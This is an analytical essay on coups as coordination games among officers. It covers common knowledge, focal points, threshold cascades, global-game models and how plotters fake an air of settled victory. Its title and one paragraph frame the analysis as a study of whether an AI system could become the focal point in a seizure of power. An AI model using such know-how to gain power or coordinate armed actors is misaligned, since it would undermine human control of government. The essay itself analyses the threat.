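# Coups as coordination games among armed actors, and whether an AI could become the focal point

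## Coups, common knowledge and focal points

A coup is an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the sitting executive, meaning the president, prime minister or monarch who actually governs. This definition follows Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which reviews the definitions in fourteen earlier studies. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". By that rule, the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed.

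### The edges of the definition

This definition is useful largely because of what it excludes. When a handful of Nepalese police revolted against their officers over poor food rations, they committed a mutiny, because nobody challenged the prime minister. A revolution comes from masses of people, and a civil war commonly draws in large parts of a population with no tie to the government, whereas people who stage a coup already hold posts in the government they want to take over. Powell and Thyne also exclude overthrows by foreign armies, such as Tanzania's removal of Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979. They include the fall of Mohammad Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 because Iranians carried it out, although they think it unlikely to have happened without the CIA. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and most coups are bloodless. It excludes plots and rumours, partly because governments have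 an incentive to invent them.

Scholars disagree about who can carry out a coup. Naunihal Singh, whose *Seizing Power* (2014) is the main statement of the coordination account of coups, requires that some part of the military, police or security forces take part. Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016) quotes his definition at length. Powell and Thyne also count civilians who hold office, for the good reason that civilian members of a government often begin the attempt alone, as Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia did in 1962, and the army decides later whether it will work. A definition limited to soldiers would therefore tend to miss failed attempts.

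An event can also belong to two categories. In Good Authority's *Was the U.S. Capitol riot really a coup*, Singh called the storming of the United States Capitol an insurrection because the people bearing arms were members of the public. Singh would have called it a coup if the military had refused to stop large demonstrations and sided with the protesters. By that reasoning, the successful Arab Spring revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt were both popular uprisings and coups.

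The self-coup, in which a sitting leader seizes more power than the law gives, is the hardest case to classify. Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria by constitutional means in 1962, then dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. Powell and Thyne removed this and similar episodes, 52 in all, from their list of coups because the executive was the one seizing power. Singh uses a looser definition and takes a self-coup in Ghana in 1975 as a first case study. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, objects that nearly every autocrat purges officers and centralises power, so a category wide enough to include such purges would stop being useful. The narrower usage is clearer, so "coup" here means an attempt against the executive and "self-coup" means an attempt by the executive.

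Edward Luttwak, a strategist who published a handbook on coups in 1968, described a coup as the infiltration of a small but critical part of the state apparatus, which the plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest (quoted in Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing*, 1999). Most of the army has not yet acted at that point, and the outcome depends largely on how many of the remaining units resist rather than stand aside. Each commander therefore has reason to wonder what the others will do, and the others are wondering the same.

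### Coordination games and equilibria

Game theorists call this kind of predicament a coordination game. Each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose, so more than one outcome can sustain itself.

The standard everyday example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A couple lose each other in a department store and have no plan for meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the store four floors and names the couple Liz and Robert. Suppose each gets 1 if they pick the same floor and 0 if they do not. If Liz expects Robert on the second floor, she gets 1 by going there and 0 by going anywhere else, and the same holds for Robert. Meeting on the second floor is therefore an equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. So is meeting on any of the other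 three floors, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one floor to another. If both pick a floor at random, they have a one in four chance of meeting.

Thinking harder does not help Robert much. He should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to be there, and she will go only if she expects him. So he has to predict what she expects him to do, which depends on what she thinks he expects her to do, and so on without a natural end.

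Michael Chwe, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, extends the idea to crowds in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge* (2015). If millions of people each want to join a march provided that a million others march too, then everyone marching and nobody marching are both equilibria. Nobody marches in the second, even though every person would like the march to happen, so an onlooker who saw the empty street might wrongly conclude that people were content.

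Officers in a coup often care a good deal who governs, whereas Liz and Robert, the lost couple, do not care which floor they meet on. The coup is still a coordination game as long as an officer would rather end up with a winner he dislikes than on the losing side.

### Private, mutual and common knowledge

Information can let people settle on one equilibrium, but whether it does depends on what each person knows about the information others have. Private knowledge is what one person knows without knowing whether anyone else does. Knowledge is mutual when everyone in a group has it, even if each of them believes that nobody else does. Common knowledge is stronger, because it also requires that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If *Ep* stands for "everyone knows that *p*", then mutual knowledge of *p* is *Ep*, while common knowledge of *p* is *Ep*, *EEp*, *EEEp*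 and so on.

Some cases depend on the upper levels, even though they can look like pedantry. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells a puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in a slightly different form in 1953. Several people in a group eating barbecued ribs get sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face except her own. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and says that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces.

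Suppose two diners, Ann and Ben, are messy. Nobody moves at the first ring. Ann sees sauce on Ben and reasons that if her own face were clean, Ben would have seen only clean faces, concluded that the cook meant him, and reached for a napkin. He did not, so her face must be messy. Ben reasons the same way about Ann, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. In general, *k* messy diners wipe their faces at ring *k*.

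The cook told Ann and Ben nothing they had not already seen. Ann knew that somebody was messy, because she could see Ben. But before the announcement, she thought her own face might be clean, in which case Ben would have seen only clean faces and not known that anyone was messy. She knew the fact without knowing that Ben knew it. Without the cook, the bell could have rung all evening and nobody would have acted differently. Their behaviour changed because the cook said aloud, in front of them all, what each of them already knew.

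A garrison could easily be in the diners' position. Every officer may know that the president has lost the army's respect, but each may doubt that the others know that their fellow officers know it too.

Nobody can work through the endless levels of belief that common knowledge requires if its definition is taken literally. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) recalls the classic problem of two army divisions, out of contact with each other, that will beat an enemy if they attack together and be routed if one attacks alone. No finite chain of "he knows that I know" gives either general complete assurance. Yet people routinely coordinate, which the paper explains by a shortcut: they treat an event that everyone plainly witnessed together as if it justified every level of belief at once. In one of the paper's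 two studies, participants watched videos in which two security guards saw a coffee spill, either in full view of each other or while hidden from each other. Asked whether a belief nested 18 levels deep would be justified, 89.5 per cent agreed when the spill was public and 17.5 per cent when it was private. The result was weaker when participants read written stories, with 63.3 per cent agreeing for public events, and some people in both studies credited the characters with common knowledge that they could not have had. The shortcut is therefore real but a little unreliable, so people could act in the mistaken belief that others are with them.

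The shortcut affects choices as well as judgements. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and colleagues, 2014) tested this with a butcher and a baker, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports the results. Participants played the baker. Dinner rolls brought a small, certain profit, and hot dog buns a larger one, but only if the butcher made hot dogs, which depended on that day's price. Of the participants who learned of a favourable price from a messenger and had no sign that the butcher knew it, about 10 per cent chose hot dog buns. The figure was just under half when both knew the price but one was unaware that the other knew, and about 90 per cent when a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone. Participants were imagining themselves in a bakery and risked only unsold buns, so the percentages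 are a poor guide to how soldiers would act, but one would expect the ordering to carry over.

The loudspeaker is a public signal, meaning a message or event that each person observes and knows the others observe too. Such signals are the closest people can come to creating common knowledge.

### Focal points

People can sometimes coordinate without a signal. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains this with the focal point, the option or person that people expect one another to settle on because it stands out to all of them.

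Schelling asked people where in New York City they would go to meet somebody they could not communicate with. A large share of the respondents, many of them Yale students, chose the clock at the information desk in Grand Central Station. Schelling explained this answer to Aaron Steelman in the interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005). In the 1950s, most male students in New England attended men's colleges and most female students attended women's colleges, and couples met in New York, where they all arrived by train. Later students almost never gave that answer. Grand Central had stood out to the earlier students because they had met people there and knew that the others had too.

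The question came out of a car trip that Schelling took across the country with two college friends. They lost one another for a while in San Antonio when a police officer made Schelling move the car. Each of the three then spent an afternoon silently working out where they should meet if it happened again in any other city. It had to be something every city has exactly one of, that any police officer could point to, and that they could reach by public transport. That left the town hall, the main police station and the main post office. All three chose the post office, because they had been collecting their letters from home at post offices along the route.

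Schelling thought focal points also matter when people can talk. Even in open bargaining, the parties have to reach a common expectation of where they will end up, and whatever stands out to both sides can produce one. This matters for soldiers, who have telephones and radios but may be unable to trust what they hear on them. The idea explains outcomes better than it predicts them, because anyone can say why a crowd gathered at the clock after it has done so, but naming the spot beforehand takes knowledge of the crowd. The American Economic Association notes that game theorists have rarely studied focal points since Schelling, partly because they seemed more a sociological mystery than something economists could analyse.

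A person can be a focal point just as easily as a place can. In a coup, the focal actor is the person or body that officers expect one another to treat as the winner.

### Ceremonies

Governments try to shape such expectations, partly through ceremony. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Chwe argued that public ceremonies create common knowledge, whatever else they do. Postrel's *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* illustrates the argument with a presidential inauguration. The words of the ceremony matter less than the fact that everyone watching knows that everyone else is watching. Afterwards, they all know who the president is and know that the others know. Chwe thinks this is politically important because supporting a ruler is itself a coordination problem, since a person is more likely to back an authority the more others back it.

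The best evidence that publicity has an effect of its own comes from a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, where Eric Arias worked with UNESCO on an audio soap opera meant to discourage violence against women. As Chwe describes the study, villagers who listened to it on a CD at home showed no significant change in attitude, while those who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting did. Both groups heard the same programme, but only the second knew that their neighbours were hearing it too. The study covered one small village, and the people who got CDs lived where the terrain blocked the sound of the loudspeaker, so some unnoticed difference between the two areas could account for part of the gap.

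Chwe also cites the political scientist Gerry Mackie on footbinding in China. Parents kept up the practice because a daughter with unbound feet would struggle to marry as long as everyone else's daughters had bound ones. It lasted more than a thousand years, then collapsed within a generation once families joined societies whose members pledged in public not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. An equilibrium that looks immovable can end quickly once people learn together that others are ready to leave it.

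### Three pictures of a coup

Political scientists compare three pictures of what happens once a coup has begun. In the first, a coup is a battle, and the stronger and more skilful side wins. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, associates this view with Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (1968, revised 2016), which stresses secrecy, speed and tactical competence. In the second, a coup is a kind of election, and the side with more support wins because people back the cause they agree with. Accounts differ on whose support counts. Kim Yi Dionne, reviewing Singh's book for Good Authority, speaks of the public, while Orbach recalls a historian who called the July 1944 plot against Hitler the last ballot in Nazi Germany, "held only among the generals". In the third, which is Singh's own, a coup is a coordination game, and the winner is the side that officers expect one another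 to join. The difference is clearest for an officer who dislikes the plotters but is sure they will win, since he would resist if the coup were an election but go along if it were a coordination game.

In each of these accounts, soldiers fight for, vote for or fall in behind human beings whom other soldiers can recognise. An AI system has no rank, comrades or uniform. Could armed people still come to expect one another to converge on it, or on a handful of people who rely on it? If something could make up for what the AI lacks, would the precautions that rulers already take against their own officers be enough to block it?

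## Why an officer joins the side expected to win

Naunihal Singh interviewed Ghanaian officers who had taken one side or the other in several coups. According to a review of his book in War on the Rocks, most said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They thought of their own interests and their soldiers, and chose the side more likely to win. People who explain themselves years later may make their motives sound better than they were, but simple arithmetic shows that such a choice can make sense even for an officer who cares who governs.

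### One commander's choice

Suppose a battalion commander learns that a coup has begun and has to decide whether to join it. If he joins and the coup wins, he can expect promotion, worth 2. If he joins and it fails, he faces prison or worse, a loss of 6. If he stays out and it wins, the new rulers will distrust him, a loss of 2. If he stays out and it fails, nothing changes for him. The numbers are invented, but their order is plausible.

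| | Coup wins | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | +2 | −6 |
| He stays out | −2 | 0 |

Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds. On average, joining brings him 2*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 6, and staying out brings him −2*p*. Joining is better when 8*p* − 6 > −2*p*, or *p* > 0.6. Equivalently, joining leaves him 4 better off than staying out if the coup succeeds and 6 worse off if it fails, so the threshold is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6.

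Now suppose he dislikes the plotters, and the shame of joining them lowers his payoff by a further 2 whether or not the coup succeeds. His payoff from joining is then 8*p* − 8, and the probability of success he needs before joining rises to 0.8. If he favours the plotters, and taking part is worth an extra 2 to him, it falls to 0.4. His opinion of the plotters matters, but his belief about the outcome can easily outweigh it. An officer who detests the coup will join if he gives it a 90 per cent chance, and one who welcomes it will stay in barracks if he gives it only a 30 per cent chance.

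Strong convictions still count. If *c* is what an officer personally loses by joining, whatever the outcome, and is negative for one who likes the coup, the bar is (6 + *c*)/10. An officer who would lose 4 or more stays out at any odds, and one who would gain 6 or more joins at any odds. If there were no penalty for staying out of a winning coup, the neutral commander's bar would rise to 0.75, so the fear of being on the wrong side afterwards helps the plotters. Harsher punishment for failed plotters hurts them by raising the bar.

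The arithmetic assumes the commander can observe *p* but not change it. That assumption fits the head of one battalion among many better than the head of the presidential guard, whose choice may decide the outcome.

### Cascades

A commander's estimate of *p* depends largely on what he sees other commanders do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the proportion of a group he would have to see join before he joined too. The payoffs above give thresholds if we assume ten commanders, each of whom estimates *p* as one-tenth of the number of others who have already joined. The neutral commander, who needs *p* to be at least 0.6, joins once six others have. The one who dislikes the coup waits for eight, and the one who favours it waits for four.

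Suppose the ten commanders' feelings about taking part differ in steps of one point, from one who would gain 6 to one who would lose 3. Their bars then run from 0 to 0.9, so the keenest joins even if no one else has, the second joins once one other has, and so on up to the last, who joins once the other nine have. The keenest commander moves alone, which is enough for the second to join. Those two are enough for the third, and this continues until all ten have joined.

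If the second commander is slightly less keen, so that taking part is worth 4 to him instead of 5, he waits for two others to join first. The keenest commander still moves, but nobody follows, because every other commander needs to see at least two battalions move. The coup stops at one commander, even though the average value of taking part has fallen only from 1.5 to 1.4.

In Granovetter's own version, 100 people stand in a square with thresholds from 0 to 99, and all of them riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, only one person riots. Granovetter suggested that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with "a demented troublemaker" among them, although the two crowds are almost identical. In general, if *F*(*r*) is the share of the group whose thresholds are at or below *r*, and a share *r* has joined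 so far, then a share *F*(*r*) will have joined at the next step, and the movement stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. A coup that collapses with one battalion in the street is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the army was loyal.

This extreme fragility depends on people never making mistakes. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates groups in which each person has a small chance of joining too early, failing to join when enough others have, or dropping out again. Most of the unpredictability vanished, because occasionally someone joined early and filled a gap in the sequence that would otherwise have stopped everyone. The effect grows with the size of the group, however, so it may be weaker in a coup, where the number of commanders who matter in the capital may be closer to ten than to a thousand.

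A far-sighted second commander who knew all the thresholds could also close the gap on purpose, because he would see that his own move would bring in the third commander and then all the rest. But he is unlikely to know them. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains why with preference falsification, in which people who have come to dislike a government hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. A government that most people hate in private can therefore have wide public support until a slight shock leads a few of them to oppose it openly and their example encourages others to do the same.

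In Kuran's model, a person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of professing something he does not believe. Those who sincerely prefer the old order therefore change sides last, just as the commander who dislikes the coup must be more confident that it will succeed before he joins. Kuran's main case is Iran. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the shah's position very secure, sixteen months before he left the country. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the shah would suppress the unrest.

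Kuran was explaining revolutions and explicitly excluded coups that merely replace one group of leaders with another. His argument about people concealing their views still applies, since an officer who complains about the president has more to lose than a shopkeeper who does. His argument about reputation applies less well. Kuran's citizens gain or suffer according to the side they publicly support and have no real hope of affecting the result, whereas a commander may bring a large share of the available force with him.

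### Private estimates and a single outcome

Unlike people in a cascade, who act in sequence and can see one another's choices, commanders in a coup may have to choose sides within the same few hours, before any of them has revealed a choice. Each then has to judge how strong the government is and how strong the others will think it is.

Let θ (theta) be the government's strength, measured as the share of commanders who must join a coup for it to succeed. If θ is zero or less, the government falls even if no one joins, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everyone does. For values in between, if the exact value of θ were common knowledge among the commanders, everybody joining and nobody joining would both be equilibria, and the theory could not predict which would occur. In 1993 the economists Carlsson and van Damme showed that if each player has a slightly different private estimate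 of the facts, only one outcome may remain. Models built this way are called global games.

*The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025), by Georgy Lukyanov of the Toulouse School of Economics, has a version simple enough to work by hand. In it, the error in each player's estimate is spread evenly over a known range. Suppose there are a great many commanders, all with the neutral payoffs above, and no estimate is off by more than 0.05.

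A commander whose estimate is −0.01 knows that θ lies between −0.06 and 0.04. He therefore sees a 60 per cent chance that the government will fall by itself, and is willing to join regardless of what the others do. So is anyone with a lower estimate, and all the commanders can work this out. If everyone with an estimate of −0.01 or lower joins, governments with a strength of up to about 0.036 will also fall. Commanders with estimates up to about 0.026 are then willing to join, which can bring down governments with a strength of up to 0.069, and the same reasoning then brings in commanders with somewhat higher estimates.

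A similar chain runs down from the top. A commander whose estimate is above 0.99 stays out even if he expects everyone else to join. Governments stronger than about 0.945 are therefore safe, so more commanders stay out, and governments stronger than 0.896 are safe too. The two chains meet at θ = 0.4. The government falls if its strength is 0.4 or less, and a commander joins if his estimate is 0.39 or less. A commander whose estimate is exactly 0.39 thinks that θ is between 0.34 and 0.44. Six-tenths of that range lies at or below 0.4, so he gives the coup a 0.6 chance of success, the minimum he needs to join.

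Small differences in the government's true strength, θ, then produce large differences in how many commanders join the coup. At a θ of 0.36, 80 per cent of them join, while at 0.44 none do. If θ were common knowledge among the commanders, either government could have stood or fallen.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) gives the rule for the case in which the errors shrink towards zero. Suppose an officer loses 1 by joining a failed coup and gains *b* by joining a successful one. An officer who believes the coup will succeed with probability *P* expects *Pb* − (1 − *P*) from joining, which is zero when *P* = 1/(1 + *b*). The marginal officer, whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff, holds this belief.

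His belief can also be worked out from what he knows about the others. Officers with lower estimates than his will join and those with higher ones will not. He has no idea whether his own estimate is among the lowest or the highest, so to him any share of joiners from none to all is equally likely. If the government falls when a share of at least θ* joins, he puts the chance of that at 1 − θ*. Setting 1 − θ* equal to 1/(1 + *b*) gives

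θ* = *b*/(1 + *b*).

The coup succeeds if the regime's strength is at most θ*. This limit is 0.5 when *b* = 1 and 0.75 when *b* = 3, so a bigger prize lets a coup topple a stronger government. For the neutral commander, who stands to gain 4 or lose 6, *b* is 4/6 and the limit is 0.4, as before. The limit would fall to 0.2 if every commander disliked the coup, with 2 to gain and 8 to lose, and rise to 0.6 if every commander favoured it.

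Here each officer knows the government's strength almost exactly, yet the marginal officer has no idea how many others will join. Like Ann and Ben, he knows the fact without knowing enough about what the others know. Soldiers probably don't reason through such chains of beliefs during a coup, and laboratory tests have given the theory's predictions only limited support. The theory is better at explaining what pushes expectations one way or the other.

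### Fitting the model to seventy years of coups

Baker and colleagues are unusual in estimating a global game from records of real coups. They used the Cline Center's list of coup attempts, which covers about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Of 10,764 country-years (one country in one year), 463 contained a failed coup and 376 a successful one. About 8 per cent of country-years had an attempt, and 45 per cent of those had a successful one.

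They split the risk of a coup into three quantities that nobody can observe directly: the benefit of taking part, the strength of the regime and the amount of error in participants' estimates. They assumed that an attempt occurs whenever the benefit is above zero, and that it succeeds when the regime's strength is below the limit the model implies. They then linked these quantities to national statistics in the way that best fitted the record of coups. Gaps in the statistics cut the main sample to 5,076 country-years, 398 of them with coups.

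The estimated benefit of a coup is lower where incomes are higher, the economy is growing faster, the regime is older and politics is more democratic, and higher where there are more protests. Estimates of government strength are less reliable because they depend only on the years with coups. Governments that do more coup-proofing appear weaker, probably because governments do more of it when they are in danger.

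Baker and colleagues needed to know how many people joined each coup to estimate the error in participants' judgement, but few records give this number. They therefore assumed that coups labelled conspiratorial in the list drew under 10 per cent of potential participants, and that those labelled popular drew over 90 per cent. All 198 conspiratorial coups failed, while 71 of the 82 popular ones and 305 of the 559 in between succeeded. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because the failure of every conspiratorial coup suggests that the outcome influenced the label.

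The estimated error is large. Its standard deviation is typically around 1.75, compared with 1 for the variation in a regime's strength around its expected value. By this estimate, real participants are far from the near-certainty of the limiting rule, so the rule works better as a benchmark than as a description of how they behave.

Baker and colleagues then changed one national characteristic at a time, each by one standard deviation, and simulated how history would have gone.

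| Change | Years with coups | Failed | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| More democracy, which lowers the benefit | −7.1% | −7.8% | −6.0% |
| More coup-proofing, which goes with lower strength | 0 | −11.9% | +15.5% |
| More reliable information | 0 | −0.2% | +0.2% |

The table contains zeros because the number of coup attempts in the model depends only on the benefit, so changes in strength or information cannot affect it. That is a strong assumption, because real plotters surely look at a regime's strength before they move. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026), for example, assumes that plotters wait until the odds justify the risk. The coup-proofing row also gives governments no reason to do less coup-proofing if weakness leads to coup-proofing and not the reverse.

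Better information barely changes how many coups succeed, but it changes who joins them. The number of coups that attract wide support and still fail drops from three to about 1.2. Three cases is a very small base, but the direction makes sense because officers who can judge a regime's strength more accurately make fewer fatal mistakes.

### What officers learn together

In Baker and colleagues' model, each person receives a private estimate of the regime's strength, and there are no public announcements. All they know in common is the regime's expected strength, and the model predicts a single outcome only if that shared knowledge is fairly vague. The ratio σ/τ² must be below about 2.51, where σ (sigma) is the error in private estimates and τ (tau) is the spread of true strength around the common expectation. With σ at 1.75 and τ at 1, the ratio is 1.75. If shared knowledge became more precise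 and τ fell to 0.8, the ratio would be about 2.7. The same government could then stand or fall depending on what officers expected of one another, and they would need something other than the facts to know which outcome to expect.

In the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), surviving earlier coup attempts makes it common knowledge that a regime is fairly strong. Officers may then not rebel, however discontented they become, because each expects nobody else to rebel.

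The worked example shows why surviving a coup does so much to protect a government. The upward chain of reasoning began with a commander who feared that the government might fall by itself. If the government has just survived a coup that would have toppled any government of strength 0.4 or less, everyone knows that θ was above 0.4. As long as the government has not weakened since, no commander has a reason to move alone, so the chain doesn't start. Commanders who expect each other to stay put then have reason to do the same, and that expectation can sustain itself.

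Little's model also has equilibria in which coups happen later, so a regime that survives its early period may still face one. The model implies that new regimes are especially prone to coups, and that conditions expected to encourage coups can have an ambiguous effect on regimes that survive the early turmoil. Baker and colleagues' figures fit the first implication. Successful coups struck regimes that had lasted under 6 years on average, compared with about 11 years for failed coups and 17 for country-years with no coup. These averages cannot distinguish learning from the simpler possibility that fragile regimes fall early.

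*Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'état* (Casper and Tyson, 2014) models two linked problems. Citizens are unsure whether enough others will protest, and members of the elite are unsure whether enough others will back a coup. A large protest pools what many citizens privately know about the leader and shows it to the whole elite at once.

Casper and Tyson find that elites "overreact" to protest because it is public. A commander who privately thinks the government is sound learns from a packed square that it may be weaker than he thought. He also knows that every other commander has seen the same square. He gives the crowd more weight than it deserves as evidence about the government because it is also evidence about his colleagues.

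If protests encourage coups by giving officers a public event to coordinate around, they should matter more where the press is free to report them. Casper and Tyson found that the link between protests and coups is stronger in those countries. This is better evidence for the coordination explanation than the overall correlation between protests and coups, which has several other explanations. *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, a study of protests and coups from 1951 to 2005, lists some of them: protests suggest that a regime is illegitimate, promise a better climate for reform after a coup and make foreign governments less likely to punish the plotters. Baker and colleagues' estimates also link protests to a greater benefit from a coup, and only weakly to a regime's strength. But their model has no public signals, so it would attribute any effect of protests on coordination to one of those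 two factors. Countries with a free press also differ from others in many ways that could affect coups, so Casper and Tyson's explanation is plausible but not established.

### Who can send a signal

Rulers and their opponents choose what to communicate, whereas no single person decides what a protest communicates. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025) model a contest between a ruler and an opponent in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*. The regime and one opposition leader both know how strong the regime is. Each can spend resources to shift citizens' private estimates of that strength, the regime upwards and the opposition downwards. Some citizens, called partisans, attack the regime whatever they hear, and neither side knows how many partisans there are when it chooses its message.

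Partisans, the commanders certain to join a coup, make the others more willing to join. If a tenth of the commanders in the worked example were partisans and the others knew it, the coup would topple governments with a strength of up to 0.46 instead of 0.40, and undecided commanders would join against governments that looked correspondingly stronger. A small core of committed plotters therefore helps a coup even when it cannot win by itself.

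Neither side spends anything on propaganda when the regime is so weak or so strong that the result is certain. Between those extremes, the opposition spends more when it values the regime's fall more, when its messages are cheaper and when citizens' private information is more precise, since people who trust their estimates respond more to a shift in them. Lukyanov and Makhmudova also conclude that a regime on the brink of collapse gives up on propaganda while the opposition increases its own. This is because the regime values survival by its margin of victory, which shrinks to zero at the brink, whereas the opposition gains the full value of the regime's fall. But in the case they solve in full, both sides spend the same positive amount at the tipping point, which fits awkwardly with this conclusion.

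The assumption that listeners take what they hear at face value is more doubtful for soldiers. Lukyanov and Makhmudova make it partly for convenience and call it a serious drawback. An officer who hears during a coup that the rebels hold the capital knows they would say so whether or not it was true. The messages in this model also work by shifting private estimates. They don't tell anyone what others have heard, so the model leaves out the special force of a public signal, despite the paper's title.

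Lukyanov's model brings that force back in. Before anyone decides, the ruler can take a visible step that uses up resources but makes attacking harder, such as filling the capital with police. In the equilibria Lukyanov examines, only rulers of middling strength do this, since the weakest would fall anyway and the strongest have little to fear. People who see the police conclude that the ruler is not one of the weakest, and nobody attacks. But steps of many different sizes could lead people to that conclusion, depending on what they have come to expect, so the model has a range of possible outcomes instead of the single outcome of the basic global game. Lukyanov also warns that when people look for clues in policy, a heavy show of force can look like fear and invite the attack it was meant to deter.

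In all these models, who can send a signal is fixed in advance. Anyone in Granovetter's square can send one by acting where others can see. Casper and Tyson's signal comes from a crowd, and Little's from the regime's survival. Lukyanov gives the power to the ruler alone, and Lukyanov and Makhmudova add one opposition leader, whom citizens never have to tell apart from rivals. Listeners in these models never ask whether the speaker is who he claims to be, or whether the other listeners will believe him, as a commander must when an unfamiliar voice on the radio announces that the government has fallen.

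## How plotters make victory look settled

A commander who hears a stranger announce on the radio that the government has fallen must judge whether the announcement is true and how the other commanders will interpret it. In Naunihal Singh's theory, the second judgement usually matters more. Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a list of 471 attempts around the world. He also spent a year in Ghana, which had ten coups or attempts between 1967 and 1981, by Anderson's count. Singh's book examines seven of them closely, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. These cases allow an unusual comparison, because the same army went through repeated coups with different leaders and different results.

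### Making a fact

Officers in a coup fear being on the losing side and fighting one another. Singh's interviewees did not want to sacrifice their soldiers' lives for a lost cause or start a firefight inside their own army, according to The Strategy Bridge. The leaders on both sides usually share this reluctance because they hope to govern the country afterwards. An officer who would like to resist therefore needs to believe that others will join him and that the conflict will end quickly.

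At the start, only a small faction is committed to the coup, and perhaps a few diehards to the government. In *Why Turkey's coup failed, according to an expert* (2016), an interview reposted on the blog meksford, Singh says that most of the military is "sitting in the middle". The plotters could not defeat all of these undecided soldiers in battle, so they try to convince them that the coup's victory is already settled.

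Plotters who announce that they have already won, or that their victory is certain, help to bring that victory about. Singh calls this "making a fact." Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, describes it as a bluff that leads senior officers to think most of the army has joined the rebels. People had long known that plotters seize radio stations. According to Orbach, Singh's original contribution was to argue that what they broadcast is just as important. A speech about the president's crimes does little for them, and an appeal for support may even hurt them because it shows that they still need it.

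Other officers' silence then appears to confirm the claim. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the plotters have won, as they say, and that otherwise the coup will fail. He also thinks that if the claim were false, there would be a 70 per cent chance that a loyal general would deny it within an hour. If an hour passes without a denial, his estimate of the chance that the claim is true rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 69 per cent. The neutral commander of the previous section, who joins at anything above 60 per cent, would now join. A second silent hour would raise the figure to 88 per cent. But the generals may be silent because they too are waiting to hear from somebody else, in which case the officers are mistaking one another's caution for consent.

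A shrewd officer would give the silence less weight if he knew that the plotters had closed the other stations. He might still join the coup if he expected other officers to believe the broadcast. Suppose one of the ten battalion commanders knows that the broadcast is false because he has just driven past a barracks the plotters say they hold. He thinks the coup will succeed if at least five of the other nine commanders join, and that each of them, independently, has a 70 per cent chance of believing the broadcast and joining. On those estimates, the coup has about a 90 per cent chance of success, so he joins. He would join as long as he put each colleague's chance of being fooled above roughly 54 per cent.

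The plotters' claim can work even if nobody believes it. If all ten commanders know that it is false, but each thinks the other nine are 70 per cent likely to believe it, all ten join and the claim comes true. A public denial can correct their mistake about one another. When a general goes on air to call the broadcast a lie, the commanders learn nothing new about the barracks, but each now knows that the others have heard the denial too.

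In some countries, plotters hardly need words to claim victory. *The Codes of Martial Music* (koranteng, 2010) collects news reports from Guinea-Bissau and Niger in which national radio replaced its programmes with military music, which correspondents described as code for a coup. Every listener knows what the music means and knows that the others do too, even though it is no evidence of who is winning.

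A claim of victory is more credible when a recognisable person makes it. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook* that when a general shows his face and says he is taking charge, people assume he would do so only if he expected to succeed. He can no longer deny his part in the coup, so he will face the full punishment if it fails. A government can also benefit from such an appearance. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos went on television in his uniform and medals to oppose a coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it.

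### What rank changes

When an officer claims to have won, rank affects who hears the claim and who believes it. In *Seizing Power*, Singh sorts coups by whether their leaders come from the top, middle or bottom of the military, and gives examples of each from Ghana.

| Leaders | Ghanaian cases | Outcome | Main resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1975 (a self-coup) | Succeeded | Meetings and the chain of command |
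| | 1978 | Succeeded | |
| Middle | 1967 | Failed | Troops under their own command |
| | 1972 | Succeeded | |
| Bottom | May 1979 | Failed | Surprise and confusion |
| | June 1979 | Succeeded | |
| | 1981 | Succeeded | |

Generals may not need to broadcast anything until the coup is over. They can call other generals to a meeting, and their orders travel down the chain of command looking like any other orders. A meeting creates common knowledge well because everyone hears the same words and can see the others hearing them. Suppose a few generals speak confidently for removing the president, and nobody answers. Those who disagree stay quiet because none of them knows who would back him up. Everyone notices the silence, so each general knows that the others let the proposal pass. The coup can go ahead even if most of them privately oppose it. Orbach compares this to C. Northcote Parkinson's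 satirical advice on winning over a wavering politician, which was to surround him with your own supporters until he thinks the vote is decided.

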